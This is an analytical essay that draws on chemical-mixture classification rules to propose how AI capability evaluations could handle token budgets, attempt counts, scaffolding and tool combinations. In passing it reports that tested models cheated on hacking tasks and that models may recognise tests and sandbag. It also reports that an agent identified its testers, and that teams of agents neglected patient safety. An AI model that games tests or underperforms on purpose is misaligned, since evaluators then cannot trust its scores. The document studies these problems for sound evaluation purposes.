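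The gain also depends on the subject. Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program. AISI found that on a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

Early progress is also a poor guide to final performance. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones, then stalled. Anyone extrapolating from those steps would have expected the two models to finish level.

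AISI's time estimates look somewhat more promising for conversion. When it raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of hacking task that one recent model could complete 80% of the time rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. For the leading models, it rose from about 2 hours to 14. These are six- and sevenfold increases, so a rough conversion factor might work for models of about the same age on similar tasks. But AISI also found that progress over the past year looks about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The factor is therefore growing, and testers would have to remeasure it for each new generation of models, which would defeat much of its purpose.

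AISI is working on ways to forecast the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones and regards the problem as unsolved. Until then, testers can avoid most conversions between budgets by starting with a large one. The record of a 100-million-token attempt also shows how far the model had got after 10 million tokens, so testers don't need a formula to estimate results at smaller budgets. A shared standard could set a high budget and have testers report the whole curve of results up to that point. If the curve is still rising at the end, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

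### How many attempts are enough?

Anterola and colleagues propose a statistical trigger for the lowest level of their cyber scale, so that the result doesn't depend on a single lucky attempt. Testers would fix the number of attempts in advance and calculate a confidence interval for the success rate. If the lower end of the interval is above zero, the model would need stronger safeguards.

The trigger does not achieve this. With one success in *n* attempts, the lower end of the 95% interval is

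1 − 0.975^(1/*n*)

After one success, the lower bound of the confidence interval is above zero for any number of attempts. For one success in ten it is about 0.25%, so Kimi K3's single completion would be enough. Requiring a lower bound above zero is therefore equivalent to requiring one success.

A rule of one success is still defensible, because a model that cannot complete the attack never will. The bigger danger is missing a capable model. A model with a true success rate of 5% has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of failing ten times in a row, so a developer who tested it ten times in good faith would more often than not conclude that it was below the threshold.

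Testers would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing that model succeed at least once. A full attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85, so 59 would cost roughly $5,000. Newer models may cost more, but the cost of tokens is unlikely to be a serious obstacle for a company that spends many millions on training.

The number of attempts would have to be the same for everyone. A model that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts will probably fail every time in 59 attempts, but has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. Without a fixed number, a developer could keep a model below the threshold by testing it little, and a critic could get almost any model above it by testing enough. Anterola and colleagues recognize that the number must be set beforehand, but they do not choose one.

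Requiring a lower bound above some positive figure, such as 5%, would make the statistical test meaningful, but ten attempts are too few. Two successes in ten give a lower bound of 2.5% and three give 6.7%, so GPT-5.5 would miss a 5% threshold with the two successes that Anterola and colleagues count and cross it with the three that AISI counts.

A better rule would allow an inconclusive result, as the eye tests do. One genuine success would put a model in the category. No successes in 59 attempts would keep it out, because its true success rate at that budget would probably be below 5%. No successes in fewer attempts would be inconclusive, and the developer would have to keep testing or apply the safeguards anyway.

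The word "genuine" matters because models sometimes cheat. AISI tested five models on hacking tasks with set rules and found that all five broke the rules in some runs. Rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model that finds a solution file left in the test environment has not shown that it can break into a network. If one success is enough to trigger safeguards, someone has to read the record of that attempt before counting it as a success.

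### Models that recognize tests

A model may behave differently when something in the task suggests that it is being tested. It may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Toxicologists don't have this problem, because a chemical has the same effect whether or not anyone is measuring it.

Testers can look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, and NAAIMES asks them to report any they find. But a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and researchers cannot yet reliably measure that. Making tests look real is also difficult. AISI once placed an AI agent in a closed test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators.

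AISI has also run an exercise comparing ten methods for detecting sandbagging. As long as detection is unreliable, a low score from a model that may have recognized the test is weak evidence of safety. More attempts do not solve this problem, since a model that holds back in one attempt may do so in all 59. High scores are less affected, because a model cannot complete an attack by holding back.

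### Joint tests by governments

Governments have begun to build shared methods for testing AI. The NAAIMES institutes first came together in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. One of their early exercises tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. It used more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts but only 40 tasks in which the model had to act as an agent, according to the network's report, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. A joint exercise in 2025 concentrated on agents, and the British and American institutes have jointly tested several models, recently including Kimi K3.

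The network's 2026 guidance is narrower than a classification system would need. It covers automatically graded tests, such as multiple-choice questions and open-ended answers that another model scores. It leaves out tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps human users, and the interpretation of results. It therefore omits the tests that matter most for OpenAI's cyber thresholds, which depend on what agents can do, and for the companies' weapons thresholds, which depend largely on how much a model helps people. For tests of agents, it refers readers to other documents, including one from NIST, the American standards institute. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as a priority for the network's next guidance.

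AI also has no counterpart to Mutual Acceptance of Data. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible, but the network's guidance does not oblige any government to accept another's results. An acceptance rule would need validated tests and some form of laboratory inspection, as the rule for chemicals did. The Last Ones does not yet qualify because, as Anterola and colleagues note, nobody has independently replicated its results. As a first step, several institutes could run the same model on it under identical conditions and compare their counts.

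The need for secrecy makes such a system harder to build for AI. The OECD can publish its test guidelines because a manufacturer's knowledge of a test does not change how a chemical behaves. But training a model on published test questions, even by accident, can raise its score without making it more capable in general. NAAIMES therefore recommends keeping questions or answers private, and Canada's AI safety institute argues that testers should be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material such as cyber datasets. Under a shared standard, the budget, scaffolding, number of attempts and scoring rules would probably have to be public, while a few trusted institutes kept the tasks private. China does not belong to the network, so it would have to accept results from tests it could not run.

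## Classifying an untested chemical mixture

Few paints, glues or detergents have test data of their own, because manufacturers use so many recipes and keep changing them. AI testers face the same problem whenever someone gives a model new tools. The GHS has rules for classifying chemical mixtures that haven't been tested.

### The order of evidence

For most health and environmental hazards, the United Nations prescribes a fixed order:

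1. If there are test data for the complete mixture, the classifier uses them.
2. If there are none, the classifier looks for tested mixtures that are similar enough for one of the bridging principles to apply.
3. If no bridging principle applies, the classifier estimates the hazard from the ingredients, using a formula or concentration limits.

Because the order is fixed, a company cannot pick the method that gives the mildest label. If a rat test of its product gives an LD50 of 280, the product is in Category 3, even if a calculation from the ingredients would have given 320, which is in Category 4.

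Physical hazards such as flammability are an exception. According to UNITAR's training slides *Classifying mixtures in the GHS*, classifying these hazards always requires data for the whole mixture, so if no such data exist, someone has to test the mixture.

Cancer, genetic damage and reproductive harm, which negotiators still disagreed about in late 2000, are exceptions of the opposite kind. Their classification normally depends on the mixture's ingredients, and a test of the mixture can change it only case by case, if the data are conclusive. Such tests can miss a real hazard. If a carcinogen makes up half a percent of a product, a study of a few hundred rats may well find no extra tumors, even though the product would cause some cancers among millions of users.

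### The six bridging principles

Each bridging principle covers one way an untested mixture can differ from a tested one. The conditions below come mainly from the European legal text, which REACH Online's *Bridging principles for the classification of mixtures* reproduces.

*Dilution.* Adding water to a poison should not make it more poisonous, so a diluted mixture can keep the category of the original. The diluent must be no more hazardous than the least hazardous original ingredient, and it must not be expected to change the hazards of the others. If the original contains a Category 2 and a Category 4 poison, for example, the diluent has to be in Category 4 or milder. Keeping the old category is cautious, and for acute toxicity the classifier may calculate a new value instead. If a mixture has an LD50 of 250, adding an equal weight of water raises the value to 500, which moves it from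 Category 3 to Category 4.

*Batching.* The classification of one tested batch can apply to other batches of the same product if the same supplier makes them or controls their production. If there is reason to believe that a new batch differs enough to change the classification, the supplier has to evaluate it.

*Concentration of highly hazardous mixtures.* If a mixture is already in the most severe category and the manufacturer increases the share of ingredients that are also in that category, the new mixture stays in that category because there is no higher one. This reasoning does not work for less severe categories, since a more concentrated Category 3 mixture may belong in Category 2.

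Interpolation within one hazard category applies when two tested mixtures have the same ingredients and the same category. A third mixture of those ingredients, with concentrations between theirs, gets that category too. If one ingredient has an LD50 of 10 and the rest of the mixture is harmless, a mixture with 5% of that ingredient has an estimated LD50 of 200, and one with 15% has an estimated LD50 of 67. Both are in Category 3, and so is any mixture between them. The principle does not apply outside the tested range. A mixture with 3% of the ingredient, for example, would have an estimated LD50 of 333 and belong in Category 4.

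In *substantially similar mixtures*, the manufacturer replaces one ingredient with another. The tested mixture contains A and B, and the untested one contains C and B. The concentration of B must be essentially the same in both, and C must replace A at an equal concentration. Data must show that A and C are in the same hazard category, and neither can be likely to affect the hazard of B.

UNITAR gives the example of a bleach that comes with a strawberry or a lemon fragrance. If both fragrances have the same skin irritation category and concentration, a test of the strawberry version also classifies the lemon one. European inspectors might not accept this. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) warns in its *Guide for enforcement of mixture classification based on bridging principles* (2024) that fragrances are complex mixtures and hard to compare, so classifiers may have to calculate the mixture's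 classification instead. The agency is stricter about surfactants, the cleaning agents in detergents. It wants the tested and untested products to contain the same surfactants, because two in the same hazard category can behave quite differently in a mixture.

An aerosol keeps the category of the unsprayed liquid if the propellant does not affect the liquid's hazards on spraying. The European version of this principle also requires scientific evidence that the spray is no more hazardous than the liquid. UNITAR limits the principle to swallowing and skin contact, because a fine mist is much easier to inhale than a liquid.

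European classifiers may use only one principle for each hazard class, except that they can combine the aerosol principle with another. A company therefore cannot start with a tested detergent, replace one ingredient, dilute the result and still rely on the original test. Each step might be reasonable alone, but the final product would have little in common with the tested one.

European authorities are also more careful about bridging from a test that found no hazard. They accept it case by case and want more confidence in the data than for a positive result. For example, if a mixture contains a known allergen above its concentration limit, a negative animal test does not rule out an allergic reaction.

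European law adds a rule for small changes in a recipe. A supplier need not evaluate a classified mixture again if its hazardous ingredients stay within set tolerances, which are relative to the original amount:

| Original share of the mixture | Permitted change |
|---|---|
| Up to 2.5% | ±30% |
| Over 2.5%, up to 10% | ±20% |
| Over 10%, up to 25% | ±10% |
| Over 25% | ±5% |

The tolerances are convenient, but they can hide a change of category. Suppose an ingredient with an LD50 of 62 makes up 20% of an otherwise harmless mixture. The mixture has a value of 310, which puts it in Category 4. Raising the ingredient's share to 21.5% is within the tolerance, but it lowers the value to 288 and moves the mixture into Category 3.

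### The additivity formula

When there is no suitable tested mixture, the classifier turns to the ingredients. For acute toxicity, each relevant ingredient needs an acute toxicity estimate (ATE). This is its LD50 if somebody has measured one, and otherwise a value derived from its category or from a range of test results. If *C* is an ingredient's percentage of the mixture, then

100/ATEmix = *C*₁/ATE₁ + *C*₂/ATE₂ + …

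Take a liquid with 20% of an ingredient at 100 mg/kg, 30% of one at 1,500, and 50% water. The classifier leaves out the water:

100/ATEmix = 20/100 + 30/1,500 = 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22

ATEmix = 100/0.22 ≈ 455

The liquid is in Category 4, which runs from 300 to 2,000.

The formula adds up fractions of a lethal dose. A rat that swallows 455 mg/kg of this liquid takes in 91 mg/kg of the first ingredient, or 91% of that ingredient's LD50. It also takes in 136 mg/kg of the second, or 9% of its LD50. These fractions add up to one full LD50, so the formula predicts that this dose will kill half the animals.

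The additivity formula assumes that the ingredients harm the body in a similar way, so that some of one can substitute for some of another. The main alternative, independent action, treats them as separate causes of death. If half an LD50 of either of two poisons kills 5% of animals, independent action predicts that the two half-doses together kill about 10% (1 − 0.95²), whereas the additivity formula predicts 50%. *Comparative toxicity of plant protection products, their active substances and mixtures*, a study of pesticides, notes that EU institutions widely accept the additive model, that it needs less data, and that researchers consider it the more cautious of the two.

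A minor ingredient can change a mixture's category. In an example from UNITAR, a liquid contains 30% of an ingredient at 150 mg/kg, 5.5% of one at 225 mg/kg and 3.5% of one at 30 mg/kg, while the rest is not acutely toxic by mouth. The result for the mixture is 293 mg/kg, just inside Category 3. The last ingredient accounts for about a third of the liquid's toxicity, and without it the liquid would be in Category 4.

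Each route of exposure needs its own calculation. UNITAR's liquid is in Category 3 if swallowed, but in Category 4 on the skin (1,155 mg/kg) and as a vapor (17.3 mg/L). For one ingredient, the classifier knows only that its vapor is in Category 3, which runs from 2 to 10 mg/L. The GHS conversion table for such cases assigns this ingredient a value of 3 mg/L, near the toxic end of the range.

### Ingredients of unknown toxicity

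The formula cannot include an ingredient that nobody has any data on. If such ingredients make up 10% of the mixture or less, the classifier uses the formula unchanged. Above 10%, the classifier subtracts their total percentage, *U*, from the 100 on the left:

(100 − *U*)/ATEmix = *C*₁/ATE₁ + *C*₂/ATE₂ + …

Suppose the manufacturer of the first liquid replaces 35 of its 50 points of water with an ingredient of unknown toxicity. The right-hand side is still 0.22, so

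ATEmix = (100 − 35)/0.22 ≈ 295

The liquid moves from Category 4 to Category 3, although nobody has shown that the new ingredient is toxic. With 33 points instead of 35, it would have stayed in Category 4, at 305.

The correction gives companies a reason to find out what is in their products, but in effect it assumes that the unknown ingredient is as toxic as the rest of the liquid, water included, which is not the worst case. If the ingredient's true LD50 were 10, the liquid's value would be about 27, which is in Category 2. The GHS therefore also requires a statement of what percentage of the mixture consists of ingredients of unknown acute toxicity.

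Ingredient data are often missing. When the US Air Force Research Laboratory applied the formula to its own mixtures, it had enough experimental data to calculate a category for only half of the mixtures. Its researchers used a computer model to predict the missing LD50 values.

### Cut-off values

A cut-off value is the concentration at which an ingredient starts to count toward a mixture's classification. It is normally 1% for acute toxicity but can be as low as 0.1% for reproductive harm. An ingredient that makes up 0.95% of a product may therefore count toward its classification for reproductive harm but not for acute toxicity.

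For some hazards, classifiers add up the ingredients above the cut-off. For example, a mixture is corrosive to skin if its corrosive ingredients total at least 5%, and an irritant if they total between 1% and 5%. A mixture with two corrosive ingredients at 2.95% and 1.5% has a total of 4.45%, so it counts as an irritant.

For cancer, by contrast, classifiers do not add the ingredients' concentrations together. A mixture with at least 0.1% of any one Category 1 carcinogen is itself in Category 1. If it contains two such carcinogens at 0.09% each, neither reaches the limit and the mixture is not classified as a carcinogen, although carcinogens make up 0.18% of it. The same approach applies to genetic damage, reproductive harm and allergic sensitization. It is crude, but it does not require knowing how potent each ingredient is, a question the GHS negotiators had left for later.

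Classifiers can depart from a cut-off value in either direction. If they have information that an ingredient is hazardous below the cut-off, they should classify the mixture accordingly. Ignoring an ingredient above the cut-off requires stronger evidence. They need conclusive data, which should also rule out that the ingredient becomes more hazardous in the mixture than it is alone. Classifiers should keep records that justify any non-standard cut-off, in case an authority asks to see them.

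### Synergy, antagonism and reactions

Ingredients can strengthen each other's effects (synergy) or weaken them (antagonism). The additivity formula includes neither, so the GHS requires the classifier to consider all available information about possible synergy. Antagonism can lower a mixture's category only if sufficient data support the change. The standard of evidence is thus stricter for antagonism than for synergy.

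Synergy is a problem for pesticides, which contain solvents and emulsifiers as well as the active substance. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reports in its *Ecotox formulation guidance* that these additions can make a product much more toxic to some organisms than one would expect from data on the active substance, and that nobody can yet predict accurately when this will happen. A duty to consider available information helps little when there is none, and the GHS does not require new tests for synergy.

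All of these calculations assume that the ingredients do not react with each other. The GHS includes this condition in its definition of a mixture, which is composed of two or more substances "in which they do not react". If a reaction during manufacture creates a new product, the manufacturer has to evaluate and classify that product afresh.

Classifying a mixture from its ingredients can give the wrong result when the ingredients react with each other. Lye and hydrochloric acid are both corrosive, but in the right proportions they turn into salt water, so the calculated classification would be too severe. Household bleach and an acidic cleaner release chlorine gas, which neither contained, and the calculation would miss this main danger.

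The United Nations allows classifiers to treat a product as a mixture even if some of its ingredients react slowly with oxygen, water vapor, or one another. It allows this because such reactions usually create too little of any new substance to affect the classification.

### How well the formula predicts animal tests

Several research groups have compared calculated categories with animal tests of finished products. Most used pesticides, because regulators have long required tests of the whole product. *Performance of the GHS Mixtures Equation for Predicting Acute Oral Toxicity* (Hamm, Allen and colleagues, 2021) had one of the largest samples, with 620 agricultural products and 51 antimicrobial cleaning products from eight companies. The calculated GHS category matched the animal test for 484 of the 671 products, or 72%.

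This is less impressive than it sounds. More than half of the products were too mild for Categories 1 to 4, so someone who skipped the calculation and put every product in the mildest group would have been right 57% of the time. The formula did much worse on the more toxic products:

| Category in the animal test | Products | Formula agreed | Formula too mild | Formula too severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
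| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 50 | 10 | 36 | 4 |
| 4 | 236 | 134 | 85 | 17 |
| 5 or unclassified | 381 | 337 | 0 | 44 |

The formula gave too mild a classification to 122 (42%) of the 290 products in Categories 2 to 4. It put 95 of those in the mildest group, for which European law requires no acute toxicity label.

The study makes the formula look worse than it is for two reasons. First, animal tests vary, and Hamm and colleagues point out that repeating the test might produce similar disagreements. Second, they counted any test result reported as a range at its most toxic end, so a product with an LD50 between 300 and 2,000 counted as 300 and went into Category 3, although it probably belonged in Category 4.

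Other studies, however, found errors in the same direction. *A comparative assessment of the CLP calculation method and in vivo testing*, by Denise Kurth and colleagues, examined pesticides under the EU's version of the GHS. The calculation underestimated toxicity by mouth or inhalation for about 45% of the products that animal tests had classified as toxic. *Comparative cytotoxicity of plant protection products and their active ingredients* found that the calculation was right for 80% of all products but missed 31% of the classified ones. Kurth and colleagues suggest that the other ingredients in a pesticide can cause such errors by changing how the body takes up and processes the active substance, even if they do not react with it.

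Agreement also depends on which products a study includes. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has its own categories for pesticides, with limits at 50, 500 and 5,000 mg/kg. *Microbial pesticides*, a review article, summarizes two more studies that used them, one by Corvaro and colleagues and one by Van Cott and colleagues. The three samples line up neatly:

| Study | Products | Share with an LD50 of 500 or less | Agreement with the animal test |
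|---|---|---|---|
| Corvaro and colleagues | 199 | 7.5% | 75% |
| Hamm and colleagues | 671 | 18% | 55% |
| Van Cott and colleagues | 210 | 35.5% | 43% |

The more toxic products a sample contained, the less often the formula was right. This pattern comes from only three studies, which may differ in other ways, but it fits the results within Hamm and colleagues' sample.

Much of the disagreement in that sample came from the EPA's limit of 5,000. Many laboratories stop testing at 2,000, so their results cannot show whether a mild product is above or below that limit. Hamm and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with all products above 500 in one group, since the EPA's warnings and rules on protective equipment become much stricter below that level. Agreement rose to 82%, but 82% of the products were above 500, so the formula did no better than putting every product in that group. Of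 the 119 products that tested at 500 or below, the formula put 81 above 500.

The same problem affects some of the highest agreement figures for other routes of exposure. Corvaro and colleagues found 94% agreement for inhalation under the European categories, but 114 of their 123 products (93%) were unclassified. For skin contact, they found 99.5% agreement in 207 products, while Van Cott and colleagues found 48% in 31 products.

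Researchers have drawn different conclusions from such results. Corvaro, Gehen and colleagues (2016) call the formula "a true replacement method" in the subtitle of *GHS additivity formula*. Hamm and colleagues describe it as promising for identifying products that are not toxic, but they had too few highly toxic products to judge the rest of the scale. Kurth and colleagues would combine it with other evidence. Their view seems the best supported, since a method that misses about a third of hazardous products should not be the only check on them. The EPA has run a Mixtures Equation Pilot Program to Reduce Animal Testing to find out whether the formula could replace oral and inhalation tests of pesticides.

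Calculation errs differently for other hazards. Among 32 products that irritated skin in animal tests, Kurth and colleagues found that the calculated classification was right for 69% and too mild for 22%. Among 90 products that irritated or damaged eyes, it was right for 56%, too mild for 6% and too severe for almost 40%. Makers of detergents, which often contain eye irritants, therefore have a commercial reason to avoid calculation.

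### The European dispute over expert judgement

Some companies classified untested products from data on similar mixtures without meeting the conditions of any bridging principle. They relied on a provision of European law that lets classifiers use expert judgement to weigh all the available evidence when data do not fit the criteria directly. In some cases they concluded that the product needed no classification.

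The European Commission's *Considerations for the improvement of CLP bridging principles* (2023) traces the problem to a contradiction in the law. One passage said to use data on similar mixtures through the bridging principles, while another listed such data among the evidence that experts could weigh. National inspectors concluded that they could not act against the companies. Most of the cases concerned skin and eye damage.

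ECHA's guide describes one of them. A company had put an untested liquid laundry detergent in Category 2 for eye irritation, citing tests of four similar detergents. Calculation from the ingredients put it in Category 1, serious eye damage, because three surfactants that can cause such damage made up 37% of the detergent, and the calculation's threshold for Category 1 is 3%.

Three of the four detergents the company cited as evidence had only been through a low-volume eye test, which cannot establish Category 2 by itself. The fourth had an inconclusive result from a test on isolated chicken eyes. The recipes also differed too much from the untested mixture. Only one of the four detergents shared any of the mixture's three surfactants, and it contained 9% of that surfactant instead of 15%. The company had tried to combine four incomplete comparisons, but ECHA requires one tested mixture that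 meets all the conditions.

The Commission proposed to make the order of evidence explicit. Experts could still weigh conflicting data on the mixture itself. They could also choose the most suitable reference if several tested mixtures met the conditions for bridging. But they could not use similar mixtures that failed those conditions. If none met them, the company would have to calculate the classification.

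Greece objected even to the limited role for experts in bridging. The Greek Delegation's *Position by Greece on the Considerations by the Commission* (2023) argued that the conditions are "either met or not met", so experts have nothing to weigh. If several tested mixtures qualified as references but had different hazard categories, Greece wanted the law to require the most protective category. Otherwise a company could choose the reference that gave the mildest label and present the choice as expert judgement.

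Greece also doubted the Commission's view that new laboratory methods had made it easy to test products without animals. It pointed out that the isolated chicken eye test can miss serious damage from solids and from surfactants, the main active ingredients of detergents. A company that cannot use bridging may therefore have no suitable laboratory test either, and the calculation may give its product a stricter label than an animal test would.

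The EU adopted the revised law, Regulation 2024/2865, in October 2024 and largely followed the Commission. Expert judgement can complement the bridging principles but not replace them, and a company that cannot apply them has to use the calculation or another method listed in the law. ECHA had already told inspectors in June to work this way. Its guide is also partly in line with the Greek position. Where several tested mixtures qualify, a company can either choose the most appropriate one and justify that choice, or use the one with the strictest classification.

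## Classifying a model with its tools and scaffolding

Like the detergent maker, a company that connects a tested model to new software has test results for one product and wants to sell another. Whether the old results still apply depends on how much the model's tools and scaffolding affect its performance when its weights stay the same. Researchers measured this repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. Some found that changing the scaffolding made almost no difference, while others found that it could nearly double a model's score.

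### The same model in different scaffolding

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave models 39 tasks that each required reproducing a scientific paper's results from its code and data. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold for programmers, but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for this benchmark.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent but only 82.1% in another scaffold, OpenCode, so CORE-Agent is not simply a bad scaffold. When models failed in CORE-Agent, they most often computed the wrong quantity, while in OpenCode they ran out of time, gave up, or could not get the necessary software to work.

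This makes it harder to classify a setup from its parts. A toxicologist can give an ingredient one acute toxicity estimate and use it in every mixture, but a scaffold's effect depends on the model. The scaffold that limited GPT-5.4's performance was the best of those tested for Claude Opus 4.6.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions that call for web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The simplest scaffold was a plain loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. Another had the model plan first, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, or 14 points higher if runs interrupted by a software fault count as failures. The gap for GPT-5.5 was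 6 points. Differences in tools may explain some of these gaps, because the plain loop had a web browser while the other scaffolds had web search and a text editor.

Before running the tests, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolding, but the results did not support this. *RoadmapBench* (2026), a test of large software upgrades, reports results that do fit the prediction. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31.3% in one scaffold and 32.2% in another, while weaker models' scores shifted by 3 to 10 points. Since the evidence is mixed, a developer should not skip a test just because its model is strong.

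Public leaderboards show similar differences. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) finds a median gap of 15.6 points between a model's best and worst scaffolds on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming bugs. Repeat entries with the same model and scaffold differ by a median of 5.4 points, so noise and small updates explain only part of the gap. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed a different leaderboard with 18 models and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did, after controlling for cost and the type of test. But developers had tailored many of those scaffolds to a single test, so the scaffolds may help less on other tests.

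Comparisons based on few tasks can mislead. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffold moved one model's score by the equivalent of four tasks out of 15, but the noise in a single run was about two tasks.

Elaborate scaffolding does not always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial scaffolds with METR's own simpler ones by the length of software task a model can complete with 50% reliability. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's plain loop in 50.7% of resamples of the results, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one fixed model in 35 successive releases of the scaffold Qwen Code and found no significant improvement on 50 programming tasks, although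 later releases used nearly twice as many tokens.

How much the scaffold matters also depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds. Agreement ranges from 0.151 on a set of web-browsing tasks to 0.852 on an earlier version of the benchmark that Nadgir and colleagues used. The lower figure is uncertain, with an interval from almost zero to 0.577, but it suggests that a result about scaffolding on one kind of task may not hold for another.

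### Specialist biological tools

*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 30 hazardous biological design problems, first without specialist software and then with six tools and up to four rounds of revision. The designs were scored against existing laboratory measurements, so nobody had to make them. The pooled score rose from 0.359 to 0.475 standard deviations above the average variant.

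Models with lower starting scores tended to gain more, but this may partly reflect chance, because a model that starts low through bad luck will usually improve on the next try anyway. Two models did slightly worse with the tools than without them. Tools that measured the wrong property could lead a model to discard good designs. Wang and colleagues tried to measure how much of the gain came from the extra rounds rather than the tools, but the comparison was too noisy.

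An average gain of 0.116 may seem modest, but averages are a poor guide when a task has several steps that all have to succeed. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, divided a protein design project into eight steps and ran each model ten times on each step. They suggest estimating the chance of completing the whole project by multiplying the success rates. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, was perfect on four steps and succeeded on the others 30%, 30%, 50% and 60% of the time, which gives

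0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7%

This is a rough estimate, since ten runs per step leave the rates uncertain. The testers also supplied correct answers to earlier steps, so a model working alone might do worse, though one that could go back and correct its mistakes might do better.

### Teams of agents

Scaffolding can also run several copies of a model as a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. The best team result was 80.8% above the single agent's, on financial analysis that divides easily into parts. The worst was 70% below, on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time.

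A team of agents may also make different choices from a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. The researchers gave the job either to one agent or to a project manager with eight programmers, all running on the same model.

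With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The test group included 28 patients with sepsis, so the team's program missed about 16 more. The gap was 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and only about 1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on this task but the smallest on another, so a model's gap on one task does not predict its gap on others.

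Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents with narrow assignments checked the finished system less often and were more likely to leave problems they noticed to someone else. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was giving one agent authority over safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements.

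This experiment measured what the agents chose to do rather than the most they could do, so it would not move a model into another capability category. It matters more for safeguards, because a developer cannot conclude from one agent's cautious behavior that nine agents will also be cautious.

### Combinations that do what no part can do

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people could also combine a capable but cautious model with a weaker, less restricted one to do harmful tasks that neither did reliably alone.

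Add-ons can combine in a similar way. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and tools that users install in an agent. In one set of controlled trials, skills that almost never caused harm alone did so in 33.6% of trials when an agent used them together. The researchers built these trials to expose the problem, so the figure does not measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

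*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two components can reach a forbidden ability together even if neither can reach it alone. A single ability with two requirements is enough for this to happen. For example, if one agent can read confidential files but not send messages, and another can send messages but not read the files, they can leak a file only by working together. Spera found dependencies of this kind in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs of agents using several tools, though the tasks were ordinary rather than dangerous. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs a similar pair, in which one agent never makes a request and the other stops whenever it is alone.

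These proofs show that testing the parts separately cannot guarantee that their combination is safe. Finding out how often real combinations are dangerous still requires testing.

### Why the gains from tools do not add up

Take a task with four steps, all of which have to succeed. A model manages the first and last steps 90% of the time and the two in the middle only 10% of the time. Tool A raises one of the weak steps to 90%, and tool B does the same for the other. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is the product of the four numbers:

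| Setup | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8% |
| Tool A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 7.3% |
| Tool B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7.3% |
| Both tools | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 66% |

Each tool alone adds about 6.5 percentage points. Adding both gains to the original 0.8% gives about 14%, but the actual figure with both tools is almost five times that. If the threshold were 50%, the model would stay below it in every test with a single tool but cross it once a user installed both.

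Multiplying works in this example because each tool makes success nine times as likely and the two together make it 81 times as likely. But it fails if both tools help with the same step, because the second tool then adds nothing. The true chance stays at 7.3%, while multiplying would give 66%. Tools can also provide alternative routes through one step, which Anterola and colleagues treat separately from steps that must all succeed. Two independent routes that each work half the time would get the model through the step 75% of the time.

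Scaffolding can produce a similar jump without any new tool. Suppose it lets the model detect a failed step and retry it, up to ten attempts in total. If the attempts are independent, each weak step succeeds 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10), and the whole task about 42% of the time. With ten attempts at the whole task but no retries of single steps, the model would succeed at least once only about 8% of the time.

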